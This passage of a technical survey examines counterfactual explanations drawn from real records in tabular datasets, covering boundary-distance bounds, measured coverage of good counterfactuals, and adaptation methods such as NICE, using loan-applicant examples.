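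In general, if an empty margin of width w separates the classes, a query at its near edge has no unlike neighbour within w, however large the dataset. Adding records on the far side can bring the distance down towards w, but no lower. How far w exceeds the distance to the model's boundary depends on where in the margin the model has put that boundary, and the margin contains no data to determine this. The lender could close the gap only by adding applicants who earn between £35,000 and £45,000, and a few dozen of them would improve these explanations more than the extra million.

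Class imbalance matters for a similar reason. Suppose a lender has approved 1,000 of 100,000 applicants and refused the rest. A refused applicant's neighbour has to come from the 1,000, and another 100,000 refusals would make no difference to it. An approved applicant's neighbour comes from the 99,000. If both classes are equally spread out, the refused applicant's expected excess is larger by a factor of 99^(1/d), which is about 10 with two features but only 1.6 with ten. (With many features, even 99 times as much data buys little.)

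*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) makes a related point about counterfactuals that an algorithm constructs. Its method uses the density of the target class, rather than overall density, to decide where to place them, because a dense region may belong to the query's own class. For retrieval, one also has to multiply the class's probability density by the number of records in the class to get λ, since a probability density integrates to 1 regardless of the class's size.

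Some experimental evidence supports treating the boundary and the nearby data as separate influences. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the lists of numbers that several pretrained networks produce from images or text. From each example, they searched within a fixed radius for a point that the classifier labels differently. They also measured the example's approximate distance to the boundary and its distance to the twentieth-nearest example of the target class. On held-out examples, distance to the boundary predicted the success and length of the search far better than the classifier's accuracy did, and adding the distance to target-class examples improved the predictions further.

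On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two of these networks led to classifiers whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point, but the search's success rate was 65 points higher with one than with the other. Retraining only the classifier, with the network fixed, also changed the success rate. So D(q) depends on the model as well as the dataset, and two lenders with identical records and equally accurate models may face different unavoidable distances.

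This evidence is indirect for retrieval, because Gemou and colleagues constructed their counterfactuals rather than retrieving them. They also measured the distance to target-class examples from the query, so their measure partly includes the query's distance to the boundary. Their search also found points across the boundary with little data around them, which they call unsupported flips. A retrieved neighbour is a real record, so there is at least one data point at its location.

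### Matching on all but two features

A neighbour can be close to the query without being sparse. In the ten-feature example, the neighbour typically differs slightly on every feature, but Keane and Smyth's definition of a good counterfactual allows at most two differences. The chance of meeting that limit must be calculated separately.

Suppose the ten features are independent and uniform, and that two values match if they are within 1% of the feature's range. A random record then matches the query on a given feature with probability 0.02, because the matching interval extends 1% to either side. There are 45 ways to choose eight features out of ten, so the chance of matching on eight or more is about

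45 × 0.02^8 ≈ 10^−12

In a dataset of a million records, the chance that at least one qualifies is about one in a million, and that record would also have to belong to the other class. Collecting more data would not realistically help here.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance. Widening it from 1% to 5% of the range raises the chance per record more than 300,000-fold, to about 4 in 10 million. Any published figure for explanatory coverage therefore means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

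Categorical features make close matches even more likely. With ten independent yes/no features, each split evenly, a random record matches on eight or more with probability 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. With seven such features and three numerical ones, the chance is about 1 in 1,900, so a table of 20,000 records would contain around ten matches. Uneven categories make matches more likely still for most people. If 90% of records share a value, a person with that value matches nine records in ten on that feature, while a person with the rare value matches only one in ten. Rounding also makes matches more likely, because incomes in whole thousands coincide far more often than incomes to the penny.

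Correlation between features can make a useful match more or less likely. If two independent quantities fix eight of the ten features between them, a record that matches on both quantities matches on all eight, and the chance of this is at least 0.02², or 1 in 2,500, which is far higher than 10^−12. But correlated features also tend to differ together. An applicant who needs a higher income would ideally see a record with the same savings, tax bill and rent, and only the income changed. People who earn more usually differ on the other three as well, so such a record may be rarer than it would be if the features were independent. Correlation makes sparse matches more common overall, but the features that still differ may not be ones that change the prediction.

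### Exact bounds for a nearest-neighbour classifier

None of the formulas so far would hold exactly in a real dataset. For a classifier that copies the class of the single nearest record (1-NN), however, one can bracket the distance to the boundary without assuming anything about density or shape. Let a be the distance from the query to its nearest like neighbour and b the distance to its nearest unlike neighbour, with "like" meaning the class that the classifier predicts, so that a ≤ b. Then

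(b − a)/2 ≤ D(q) ≤ b

The upper bound holds because the classifier assigns the neighbour's class to the neighbour's own position, unless an identical record has a different label. The lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. If the query moves a distance t in any direction, its nearest like neighbour is at most a + t away and every unlike record is at least b − t away. If t < (b − a)/2, then a + t < b − t, so the nearest record still has the original class and the prediction does not change.

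*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) uses the same lower bound to guarantee that small disturbances will not change a prediction. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) states that the boundary can be this close only when the query lies on the straight line between its two neighbours.

In the earlier example, the drinker has had 8 units, and the stored cases are over the limit at 6, 9 and 9.2 units and under it at 3 and 5. His nearest like neighbour is 1 unit away and his nearest unlike neighbour is 3 units away, so the boundary must be between 1 and 3 units away. A 1-NN classifier puts it halfway between the records at 5 and 6 units, which is 2.5 units away, so the excess is 0.5. If the person with 6 units were missing, the nearest unlike neighbour would still be the person with 5 units, but the boundary would be halfway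 between 5 and 9, which is 1 unit away, and the excess would be 2.

Subtracting the lower bound from b shows that the excess of a 1-NN classifier is at most (a + b)/2, the average of the two distances. This bound is useful in practice because a and b can be computed without knowing where the boundary is. For the refused loan applicant, with Dev at 0.150 and Ann at 0.175, the boundary is between 0.0125 and 0.175 away. This is a fourteenfold range, so Ann's record alone is a poor guide to how small a change would have been enough. As like records accumulate around a query, a shrinks towards zero and the range narrows to between b/2 and b.

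The upper bound fails for classifiers that take a vote among several neighbours, since the others can outvote a single unlike record.

### How hard it is to find the closest counterfactual

Retrieving a neighbour takes one pass through the records. Finding the closest point that would get a different prediction, whether or not it is in the dataset, can be much harder, even for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the difficulty depends on the distance function. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, worked out when this search takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

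With Euclidean distance, the closest point that the classifier assigns to another class can be found in polynomial time, as long as the number of voting neighbours k is fixed. The points equally far from two records form a flat surface, so the region where the classifier predicts a given class consists of pieces with flat sides. There are polynomially many pieces, and standard convex optimisation finds the closest point in each. The time grows roughly as the size of the dataset to a power proportional to k, and it has been shown that an algorithm without k in the exponent is unlikely to exist. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, had already computed the exact distance for 1-NN models by solving a list of such optimisation problems, and had obtained upper and lower bounds for larger k.

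With the L1 norm, which adds up the feature differences, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, even for a 1-NN classifier with only one record in each class. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none can. Barceló and colleagues prove the result by encoding the knapsack problem as a counterfactual search. Each feature is an item whose weight is the distance added by changing it and whose value is how far the change moves the query towards the other class. Finding the smallest total change that reaches the other class then amounts to packing a knapsack. The problem is also NP-complete for yes/no features when distance is the number of features that differ.

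These results are awkward for tabular data, where people tend to prefer the L1 norm or a count of differences. But they concern the worst case as the number of features grows, and a table with ten yes/no features has only 1,024 possible points to check. In the researchers' experiments, computing explanations on a laptop was practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand records. In one experiment, a 1-NN classifier labelled an MNIST image as a 4, and the closest counterfactual changed 13 of its 784 pixels to make the label a 9. By the bounds above, the nearest stored 9 differs from the image in at most 26 more pixels than the nearest stored 4 does, but the total number of differing pixels may still be large.

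Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove that even approximate answers can be intractable to compute. They consider models that take yes/no inputs and output a number, and a search that minimises a weighted sum of the squared error from the requested output and a penalty for changing the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks, sets of decision trees and k-nearest-neighbour models.

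Retrieval can still be a reasonable approximation in the simpler problem of changing a 1-NN classifier's prediction. With d yes/no features, any counterfactual differs from the query in at least one feature and the neighbour differs in at most d, so the neighbour is at most d times as far away as the closest counterfactual. This guarantee is weak, but finding the neighbour takes almost no computation. Artelt and colleagues themselves suggest aiming for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one, which is a fair argument for starting from a real record.

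### Measured distances between classes

Researchers who study how easily small disturbances fool image classifiers have measured nearest unlike neighbours on a large scale, though for a different purpose. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for each image's closest training image with a different label. Their distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset, next to the size of disturbance that experimenters typically allow:

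| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had similar duplicates. If "unlike" means having a different recorded label, such a duplicate is an unlike neighbour at distance zero, and the explanation would list no differences.

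*OCCAM* (2024) reports gaps between the 200 classes of another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, under three distance functions and in the feature spaces of several neural networks. It mainly shows that the gaps are not zero, which is a weak claim.

Suppose a disturbance of 0.1 is enough to change a network's prediction for an MNIST test image. The boundary is then at most 0.1 away, while the nearest training image of another digit is at least 0.812 away. If the network classifies that training image correctly, almost nine-tenths of the distance to it is excess. More handwritten digits would probably not remove this excess, because the disturbed image still looks like the original digit and nobody writing a different digit would produce it. Some of the excess therefore arises because the model's boundary runs through places where no real case of the other class could be, rather than because data are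 missing.

The choice of distance also inflates the MNIST figures. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so even two drawings of the same digit can differ by almost 1 at some pixel along the edge of a stroke.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions, so classes that look separate may have close pairs too rare to appear. The formula for the excess shows that when the data vary in many dimensions, the nearest unlike records can be far apart even if the classes touch, and no feasible increase in sample size would reveal that they touch. A large measured gap may therefore be due to an empty margin between the classes or to thin coverage.

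### Where real tables depart from the model

The idealised calculation overestimates the excess for a real table when features are strongly correlated. If ten features vary mostly along three directions, the excess should be closer to the 0.07 for three dimensions than to the 0.47 for ten. Records may well thin out towards the boundary if the classes form distinct groups, and the calculation then underestimates the excess because the density there is below the class average. Curved boundaries change the share of the ball that lies in the other class, which can raise or lower the excess.

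The model does not apply to a table in which half the features are categorical, because such data has no uniform density or flat boundary, and its distances rise in jumps. One applicant may have an unlike neighbour who matches in every category, while another, who differs from the first only in renting instead of owning a home, has no such neighbour.

The exponent 1/d explains why coverage can stay poor in a large dataset, and the matching probability explains why sparse neighbours should be even rarer when features are numerical. Neither gives a figure for a particular dataset, because λ near the boundary is usually unknown and can't be replaced by the total number of records. Keane and Smyth instead counted good counterfactuals in real datasets.

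## Counts of good counterfactuals in real datasets

Keane and Smyth counted good counterfactuals in 20 public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, choosing ones that researchers in case-based reasoning often use. In each dataset, they compared every case with every case of a different class. A pair counted as good if it differed in at most two features, and numerical values matched only if they were exactly equal.

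In 19 of the 20 datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs were good. The exception was the blood-alcohol dataset, at 1.5%. Seven of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs compared | 1–2 differences | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 19 million | 1.5% | 23% | 3% | 72% |
| Iris (flowers) | 150 | 4 | 7,500 | 0.3% | 8.8% | 91% | – |
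| Votes (US Congress) | 435 | 17 | 44,800 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Yeast (proteins) | 1,484 | 8 | 855,300 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 94.9% |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 4,177 | 10 | 15.6 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| German credit | 914 | 20 | 177,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Sonar (echoes) | 208 | 60 | 10,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A share given as 0% is one that rounds to zero. The published percentages for Votes add up to only 92%. Abalone is listed with 15.6 million pairs, but its 4,177 cases can form only 8.7 million distinct pairs. The researchers may have counted each pair once in each direction, which would not change the percentages.

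The blood-alcohol result held across repeated samples. Keane and Smyth used a model of blood alcohol to generate several large case bases, drew more than 50 smaller ones from them, and found the same shortage every time.

The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché and Hervier, 2023) attributes the scarcity of good counterfactuals to the low density of the data. That is part of the reason, but the number of features also matters. A good pair has to match on only two features in Iris but on 58 in Sonar.

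A dataset in which good pairs are very rare can still contain a good partner for every case, so Keane and Smyth can't conclude from these percentages that few queries will have a good counterfactual. They also measured explanatory coverage, the share of cases with a good partner, which they modelled on older work about how many problems a case base can solve.

### From solving problems to explaining them

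A case-based system solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Its predictive competence is the range of problems it can solve this way. The idea became important because large case bases are slow to search, and Smyth and Keane (1995) looked for ways to delete cases without losing competence.

Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, describe competence with two sets. A case's coverage set contains the problems it can solve, and a problem's reachability set contains the cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list all future problems, they use the stored cases as a sample and check which of them the others could solve. In their tests on package holidays and residential properties, a problem counted as solved if the retrieved case was similar enough to it.

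Keane and Smyth replace "c solves c′" with "c explains c′", meaning that c is a good counterfactual for c′. Explanatory coverage is the share of stored cases that some other stored case explains.

If one case explains another, the second also explains the first, which is not always true of solving. When c and c′ belong to different classes and differ in two features, each is a good counterfactual for the other, so a good pair covers both cases.

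Explanatory coverage has the same weakness as the older measure. Leake and Wilson define competence as the fraction of all problems that a system would solve correctly, and note that the real distribution of problems is unknown. For example, most of a lender's records might be approvals, while nearly everyone who asks for an explanation has been refused. Coverage averaged over the records would then mostly describe approved applicants, who rarely ask for explanations.

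### Good pairs and covered cases

Four invented applicants show how the share of good pairs and the share of covered cases come apart:

| Applicant | Age | Income | Home | Job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 30 | £28,000 | Rents | Nurse | Refused |
| Gus | 50 | £35,000 | Owns | Driver | Refused |
| Hana | 30 | £36,000 | Rents | Nurse | Approved |
| Ivo | 50 | £45,000 | Owns | Driver | Approved |

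In four pairs, the two people have different outcomes. Fay and Hana differ only in income, as do Gus and Ivo, while the other two pairs differ in all four features. Half of the pairs are good, but everyone has a good counterfactual, so explanatory coverage is 100%. If Ivo were instead a 30-year-old nurse who rents, Fay would have two good partners and Gus would have none. Half of the pairs would still be good, but coverage would fall to 75%.

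The gap between coverage and the share of pairs that are good widens as the dataset grows. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants each have exactly one good counterfactual among 1,000 approved applicants. Then 1,000 of the million pairs are good, or 0.1%, but coverage is still 100% because every refused applicant has a good counterfactual.

Adding records from the same source doesn't change the expected share of good pairs, because two random cases are still as likely to form one. But it gives each case more possible partners, so coverage tends to rise. One therefore cannot tell from the share of good pairs whether a dataset is large enough to explain its cases. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million is 285,000 good pairs, or an average of about 61 good partners per case (half that if the researchers counted each pair twice). That average doesn't suggest a general shortage, though some cases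 may have hundreds of good partners and others none.

A near-zero percentage of good pairs is more informative for small datasets. If Sonar's 100% is correct to one decimal place, the dataset has at most five good pairs, which can cover at most ten of its 208 cases. In Abalone, a share that rounds to zero could still include enough good pairs to cover every case.

Keane and Smyth report that just over 20% of Abalone cases have a good counterfactual when values within a tolerance of 0.02 count as matching. The figure rose from 0% because they relaxed the matching and counted cases instead of pairs. The change in counting alone could explain the rise, because 20% of the cases is about 835, and 418 separate pairs, about 0.005% of all pairs, would be enough to cover them.

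Across five datasets, with tolerances of 1–2%, average coverage was about 11%. Coverage was 6% in one of them, a wine dataset with 6,400 cases, 12 features and 7 classes (not the 178-case wine dataset among the original 20). Keane and Smyth obtained 559 explanation cases from this dataset, meaning good pairs with one member marked as the query. Even if only half of the 41 million possible ordered pairs have different classes, 559 is less than 0.003% of that half. Both figures use the same tolerance, so the difference between 0.003% and 6% comes entirely from what is being counted.

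These coverage figures are much better evidence that good counterfactuals are scarce than the counts of pairs are. Average coverage is 11%, so about nine cases in ten have no good counterfactual in the data. This is why Keane and Smyth adapted existing pairs to new queries, which raised coverage greatly. But the average comes from only five datasets.

Researchers have since mixed up the two quantities. Smyth and Keane restate the first experiment correctly, as a share of counterfactuals. *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (Temraz and Keane, 2021) describes the same result as good pairs making up under 1% "of all instances", rising to about 5% with some tolerance. A reader could take this to mean that 99% of cases lack a good counterfactual, but the first experiment did not measure how many cases lack one.

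### Exact matching and later counts

Exact matching exaggerates differences in numerical features because it treats incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 as different, just as it does £30,000 and £300,000. According to Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, only 93 of the 622 UCI datasets available in May 2022 had any categorical features, so the problem affects most of the collection.

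Keane and Smyth acknowledge that exact matching is conservative, but say that good counterfactuals are typically still rare when a tolerance is allowed. In a liver dataset, a tolerance of 0.025 gave only 4% coverage. Temraz and Keane later used a tolerance of 10% of a feature's standard deviation, and Warren and colleagues used 20%. If values are spread evenly over the range, 20% of a standard deviation is nearly 6% of the range, more than twice what Keane and Smyth allowed. Figures from these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

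Warren and colleagues counted counterfactuals in seven datasets, but only those with at least one categorical difference, because an earlier user study had suggested that people learn more from categorical features. Their percentages are shares of the number of cases:

| Dataset | Cases | Features (categorical) | Exactly 2 differences | Exactly 3 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 4,748 | 5 (2) | 27.4% | 96.3% |
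| Contraceptive choice | 1,425 | 9 (7) | 73.7% | 94.5% |
| Cleveland heart | 303 | 13 (7) | 0% | 0% |
| Horse colic | 300 | 26 (19) | 0% | 0% |
| Credit | 690 | 15 (9) | 0% | 0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 (13) | 0% | 0.3% |
| Thyroid | 2,753 | 28 (22) | 0% | 0% |

Good native counterfactuals can be common. In the contraceptive dataset, at least 73.7% of cases seem to have one. This figure is a minimum because the count leaves out counterfactuals whose differences are all numerical. For the same reason, a dataset with 0% in the table may still have some good counterfactuals.

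Warren and colleagues found no relationship between the number of categorical features and the number of good counterfactuals. The thyroid and contraceptive datasets had opposite results, although almost the same proportion of their features are categorical (79% and 78%). The total number of features is a more likely explanation. A good pair must match on 7 features in the contraceptive data and 26 in the thyroid data, and the chance of a match falls quickly with each extra feature, as in the earlier calculation for independent features.

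They also report that raising the tolerance to as much as one standard deviation made no material difference. This is surprising, because if a feature follows a bell curve, two random values lie within 0.2 standard deviations of each other about 11% of the time and within one standard deviation about 52% of the time. Mismatches in the categorical features may have ruled out most pairs anyway, but that can hardly be true of the blood-alcohol data, where three of the five features are numerical.

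### Why two features

A counterfactual counts as good if it differs from the query in at most two features, but the evidence for this limit is thin. Keane and Smyth reject the usual working-memory argument and rely instead on category-learning experiments by Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987). In those experiments, people's preference for single-feature differences could disappear when they knew how the features were related. A loan applicant knows quite well how income, rent and savings are related, and wants to understand a decision rather than learn a category.

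Warren and colleagues write that later user studies found that people prefer two or three feature differences, citing *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020). That study had 164 participants, but its abstract lists concreteness, coherence and relevance as the decisive qualities and does not mention the number of features.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of features in an explanation. They asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model that mentioned one, two or three features. Each participant saw one of three types: a plain list of reasons, a counterfactual, or a more complex "even if" statement. Across all types, participants found explanations with two or three features understandable in more than 80% of ratings,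 compared with fewer than 75% for one feature, and two features did slightly better than three. The share rated detailed enough rose from about 35% with one feature to 50% with two and 60% with three.

The peak at two features, which Liedeker and colleagues see as agreeing with Keane and Smyth, comes from averaging different trends. Plain explanations became more understandable with each added feature, "even if" explanations became less so, and counterfactuals got similar ratings whatever the number of features. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer two features to three in counterfactuals. It also cannot show where a real limit might lie, because nobody saw more than three.

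Raising the limit from two to three would increase the share of good pairs from 1.5% to about 24.5% in the blood-alcohol data and from 0.3% to 9.1% in Iris. In Abalone, German credit and Sonar, the share would still round to zero. The shortage of good pairs is therefore a firmer finding for tables with many features than for those with few.

### Few differences can still be large

Hana would still be a good counterfactual for Fay if Hana earned £236,000, because the rule counts only the number of differences, not their size. Keane and Smyth concede that a counterfactual with two differences may not be an ideal explanation, and they use distance as another stand-in for quality.

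The rule also accepts partners that a search for the nearest unlike neighbour would miss. Keane and Smyth describe a good counterfactual as a nearest unlike neighbour with at most two differences, but their formula includes any case from another class with at most two differences. Suppose a refused applicant could be paired with either of two approved ones. The first differs only in owning a home, which gives a distance of 1 on the measure that Brughmans and colleagues use. The second differs on ten numerical features by 3% of the range each, which gives a distance of 0.3. Retrieval returns the second, which has ten differences, but the applicant still counts as covered because of the first. Explanatory coverage is therefore an upper limit on how often plain retrieval gives a good counterfactual, and the true rate may be well below it.

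### Who is covered

Keane and Smyth report coverage only for whole datasets, but it can differ greatly between classes. Suppose a lender has 1,000 refused applicants and 100 approved ones, and the only good counterfactual pairs match each approved applicant with a different refused one. Coverage is then 100% for approved applicants, 10% for refused applicants and 18% overall. If the class sizes were swapped and there were still 100 such pairs, overall coverage would still be 18%, but every refused applicant would have a good counterfactual. A lender that wants to explain refusals therefore needs the coverage for refused applicants alone.

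*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence for demographic groups. It used real records from Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, as counterfactuals. A record was available to a person only if a chain of small, permitted steps between real records led to it, so nobody could change race or become younger. The study then counted how many people had an available counterfactual within a set Euclidean distance.

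With a limit of 0.1, they could cover at most 12.31% of the women and 12.78% of the men. With a limit of 0.8, they covered all the women and 99.31% of the men. Coverage depended far more on the distance allowed than on gender. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also audits subgroups, but it prefers measures of fairness that depend little or not at all on the cost of the change. In the Adult data, such a measure would hide the main reason people lack a close counterfactual.

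Differences by race were larger. Fragkathoulas and colleagues needed seven records and a distance of up to 0.93 to cover every Black woman, but only one record within 0.49 to cover all the Asian and Pacific Islander women. They interpret this as a greater barrier for Black people. The difference may partly reflect group size, since the Black subgroups were also the largest and the distance needed to cover everyone depends on the person farthest from a counterfactual.

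The percentages exclude anyone with no available counterfactual. This exclusion partly guarantees full coverage and leaves the people worst served by the dataset out of the comparison.

### Which cases to keep or add

The older work on competence suggests a way to choose records for explanation. Smyth and McKenna pick the case with the largest coverage set, remove every case it covers, and repeat until none is left. Dasarathy thinned the data for a nearest-neighbour classifier in much the same way. If a record covered the cases it explains rather than those it solves, the same procedure would find a small set of records that explains every case for which a good counterfactual exists. Fragkathoulas and colleagues use a similar method to pick a fixed number of records that cover as many people as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but their method is guaranteed to cover at least 63%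 as many people as the best set would.

A new record is worth adding if it would be a good counterfactual for cases that have none. In the version of the example where Gus has no partner, adding one approved 50-year-old driver who owns his home would raise coverage from 75% to 100%, while adding approved young nurses would not give Gus a good counterfactual, however many were added. The most useful additions seem likely to be found near queries that are close to the boundary and have few records beyond it, although a lender cannot choose who applies.

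Temraz and Keane instead build new minority-class cases for majority-class cases that have no good partner, using existing good pairs. Their aim is to train better classifiers on unbalanced data. Adding these synthetic cases to a case base would raise its measured explanatory coverage, but the lender could not truthfully present them as people who got the loan.

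## Methods that adapt the neighbour when it is too far away

When the nearest unlike neighbour is distant or differs in many features, a program can still use it to build a synthetic counterfactual. The program usually copies some of the neighbour's values into the query and gets the model's prediction for the result. The user no longer sees a real person's record, but the explanation can be much simpler and closer to the query.

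### Reusing a good pair from elsewhere in the data

Only about 11% of cases in five datasets had a good native counterfactual. Keane and Smyth pair each of these cases with its counterfactual and use the pairs as patterns for the other cases. A pair's match features are those on which the two records agree within the tolerance, and its difference features are the one or two on which they disagree. Either record can serve as the query, so each good pair supplies two explanation cases.

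Their method has five steps:

1. Find the explanation case whose first record is most similar to the query.
2. Keep the query's own values on the pair's match features.
3. Copy the values of the difference features from the pair's second record.
4. Give the result to the model. If its class differs from the query's, it is a good counterfactual, because it cannot differ from the query in more than two features.
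5. Otherwise, go through the other records of the second record's class, starting with the one most similar to the query. Copy their values on the difference features instead, until the class changes. If no record works, the method fails.

In the earlier example, the bank refused Fay, a 30-year-old nurse who rents her home and earns £28,000. It approved Hana, who differs from Fay only in earning £36,000. Suppose it also refuses a 34-year-old teacher who rents and earns £26,000, and no approved applicant is a good counterfactual for him. Of the refused applicants who belong to a pair, Fay is the most similar to him, so the program keeps his age, home and job and copies Hana's income of £36,000. If he would still be refused, the program tries the incomes of other approved applicants, such as Ivo's £45,000. If that income is enough, the teacher learns that a higher income alone would have changed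 the decision, although the data may contain no teacher of his age who rents and earns that much.

To test the method, Keane and Smyth set aside a random tenth of the cases as queries, built explanation cases from the rest, and averaged the results over ten rounds. The first four steps raised average coverage from about 11% to just over 40%, and the fifth raised it to just under 94%. In the wine dataset, 559 explanation cases were enough to raise coverage from 6% to almost 90%.

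The fifth step helps so much because it needs far less from the data than retrieval does. A good native counterfactual has to match the query on all but two features, whereas the fifth step needs only a record with suitable values on one or two features, regardless of its other values. In the earlier idealised calculation, the expected excess was 0.47 with ten features but only 0.022 with two. The method doesn't get the full benefit because it tries records in order of their overall similarity to the query and stops at the first that works, which may not have the closest values on the features that change.

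Keane and Smyth also measured how far the new counterfactuals were from their queries, relative to the average distance within the native good pairs. This ratio averaged about 1.2 after the first four steps and was highest in the liver dataset, at 1.55. For counterfactuals from the fifth step, it averaged about 1.1 and was below 1 in three of the five datasets. When they took the closer of the two results wherever both existed, the ratio was below 1 in all five. The ratios compare different groups of cases, because the native average comes only from the minority that already had a good counterfactual.

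### Using several pairs

The nearest pair can have the wrong difference features. If the pair most like the teacher differed only in housing, the program would try only other kinds of housing, and it might find none that would get him the loan. Smyth and Keane therefore use the k nearest pairs. For each pair, their program builds one candidate from the second record and one from each other record in the same class as the second. It discards the candidates that fail a check with the model and ranks the rest by similarity to the query.

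The check is also stricter. The model has to put the candidate in the same class as the record that supplied the new values, whereas Keane and Smyth accepted any class other than the query's. With only two classes the rules are equivalent. (The printed pseudocode compares the query with the neighbour to decide which features to copy, which would simply reproduce the neighbour. The text describes what is presumably the intended version, which takes the features from the pair.)

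Smyth and Keane tried values of k from 1 to 100 on ten datasets. With a large enough k, coverage exceeded 80% on all ten. On average, it was almost twice that of the single-pair method with its fifth step. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the single-pair method must have covered about half of the queries or fewer in at least one dataset, well below its 94% average in the first study. The stricter check may partly explain the difference, as may the researchers' limit on the number of stored pairs, which they set at twice the number of queries. The 94% average therefore depends on the set-up.

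Using more pairs also reduced the distance to the query to about a third of what a single pair gave without the fifth step. The best distances usually needed a larger k than the best coverage did, so continuing the search after finding a first valid counterfactual was worthwhile. The variety of the explanations, measured as the share of a dataset's features that appeared among the changes, roughly tripled. Even so, that share was only 25% for the credit dataset, compared with over 80% for Abalone.

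### Copying from one neighbour until the class changes

The NICE algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues does not need good pairs. It starts with the query's nearest unlike neighbour, however distant, and lists the features on which the two differ. For each listed feature, it makes a candidate by copying only that value from the neighbour into the query. It then scores the candidates with a reward function and keeps the best one. If that candidate still has the query's class, NICE repeats the process from it with the remaining features.

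This search always finds a counterfactual if the data contain at least one eligible neighbour. If no smaller set of changes alters the class, the program copies all the differing values. This produces the NUN itself, which the model already puts in another class.

The reward depends on the model's score f, which runs from −1 for one class to 1 for the other. Let ŷ be the query's predicted class, written as −1 or 1. The progress that a candidate makes is

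gain = ŷ · (f(previous) − f(candidate))

where "previous" is the best candidate from the last round, or the query itself in the first. There are three versions of the reward:

- sparsity: R = gain
- proximity: R = gain / (d(q, candidate) − d(q, previous))
- plausibility: R = gain × (error(previous) − error(candidate))

In the last version, "error" is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the data.

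Suppose a model approves loans with a score above 0 and gives an applicant −0.50. To keep the arithmetic simple, each copied value adds a fixed amount to the score:

| Feature | Applicant | NUN | Gain | Added distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | £2,000 | £4,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Income | £30,000 | £42,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Years in job | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
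| Home | Rents | Owns | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

The sparsity version first copies the neighbour's home ownership, which has the largest gain and raises the score to −0.10. This is still too low for a loan, so the program copies the neighbour's income next, and the score rises to 0.20. The applicant learns that owning a home and earning £42,000 would have got them the loan. This counterfactual changes two features and has a distance of 1.15.

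The proximity version copies the savings, then the income, then the years in the job, which takes the score to −0.35, −0.05 and finally 0.05. This makes three changes, but the distance is only 0.30 and the applicant doesn't have to buy a home. The NUN itself differs from the applicant in four features and is at a distance of 1.30. Brughmans and colleagues found that, in practice, the two versions often lead to the same explanation.

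With four differing features, the program needs at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 predictions from the model. It never reverses a choice, which saves time but can leave an unnecessary change in the explanation. If copying the savings added 0.20 to the score and copying the income added 0.52, the proximity version would still copy the savings first, because they would add 4.0 per unit of distance and the income only about 3.5. It would then copy the income and stop, although the income alone would have been enough.

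The plausibility formula can favour the wrong candidates. Its second factor is negative whenever the error rises, and Brughmans and colleagues expect a mixture of two records to have a higher error than either of them. If two candidates raise the error equally, the one that makes less progress towards the other class gets the higher reward. A candidate that raises the error and moves the score in the wrong direction gets a positive reward, because both factors are negative. The researchers concede that the function has downsides, but report that it still worked in their tests on 40 datasets.

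NICE always returns a counterfactual but cannot limit how many features differ from the query. Keane and Smyth's method limits the differences to two but sometimes returns nothing. No method can guarantee both a counterfactual and a limit of two differences, because for some queries no change to two features alters the prediction.

### Choosing the order in advance

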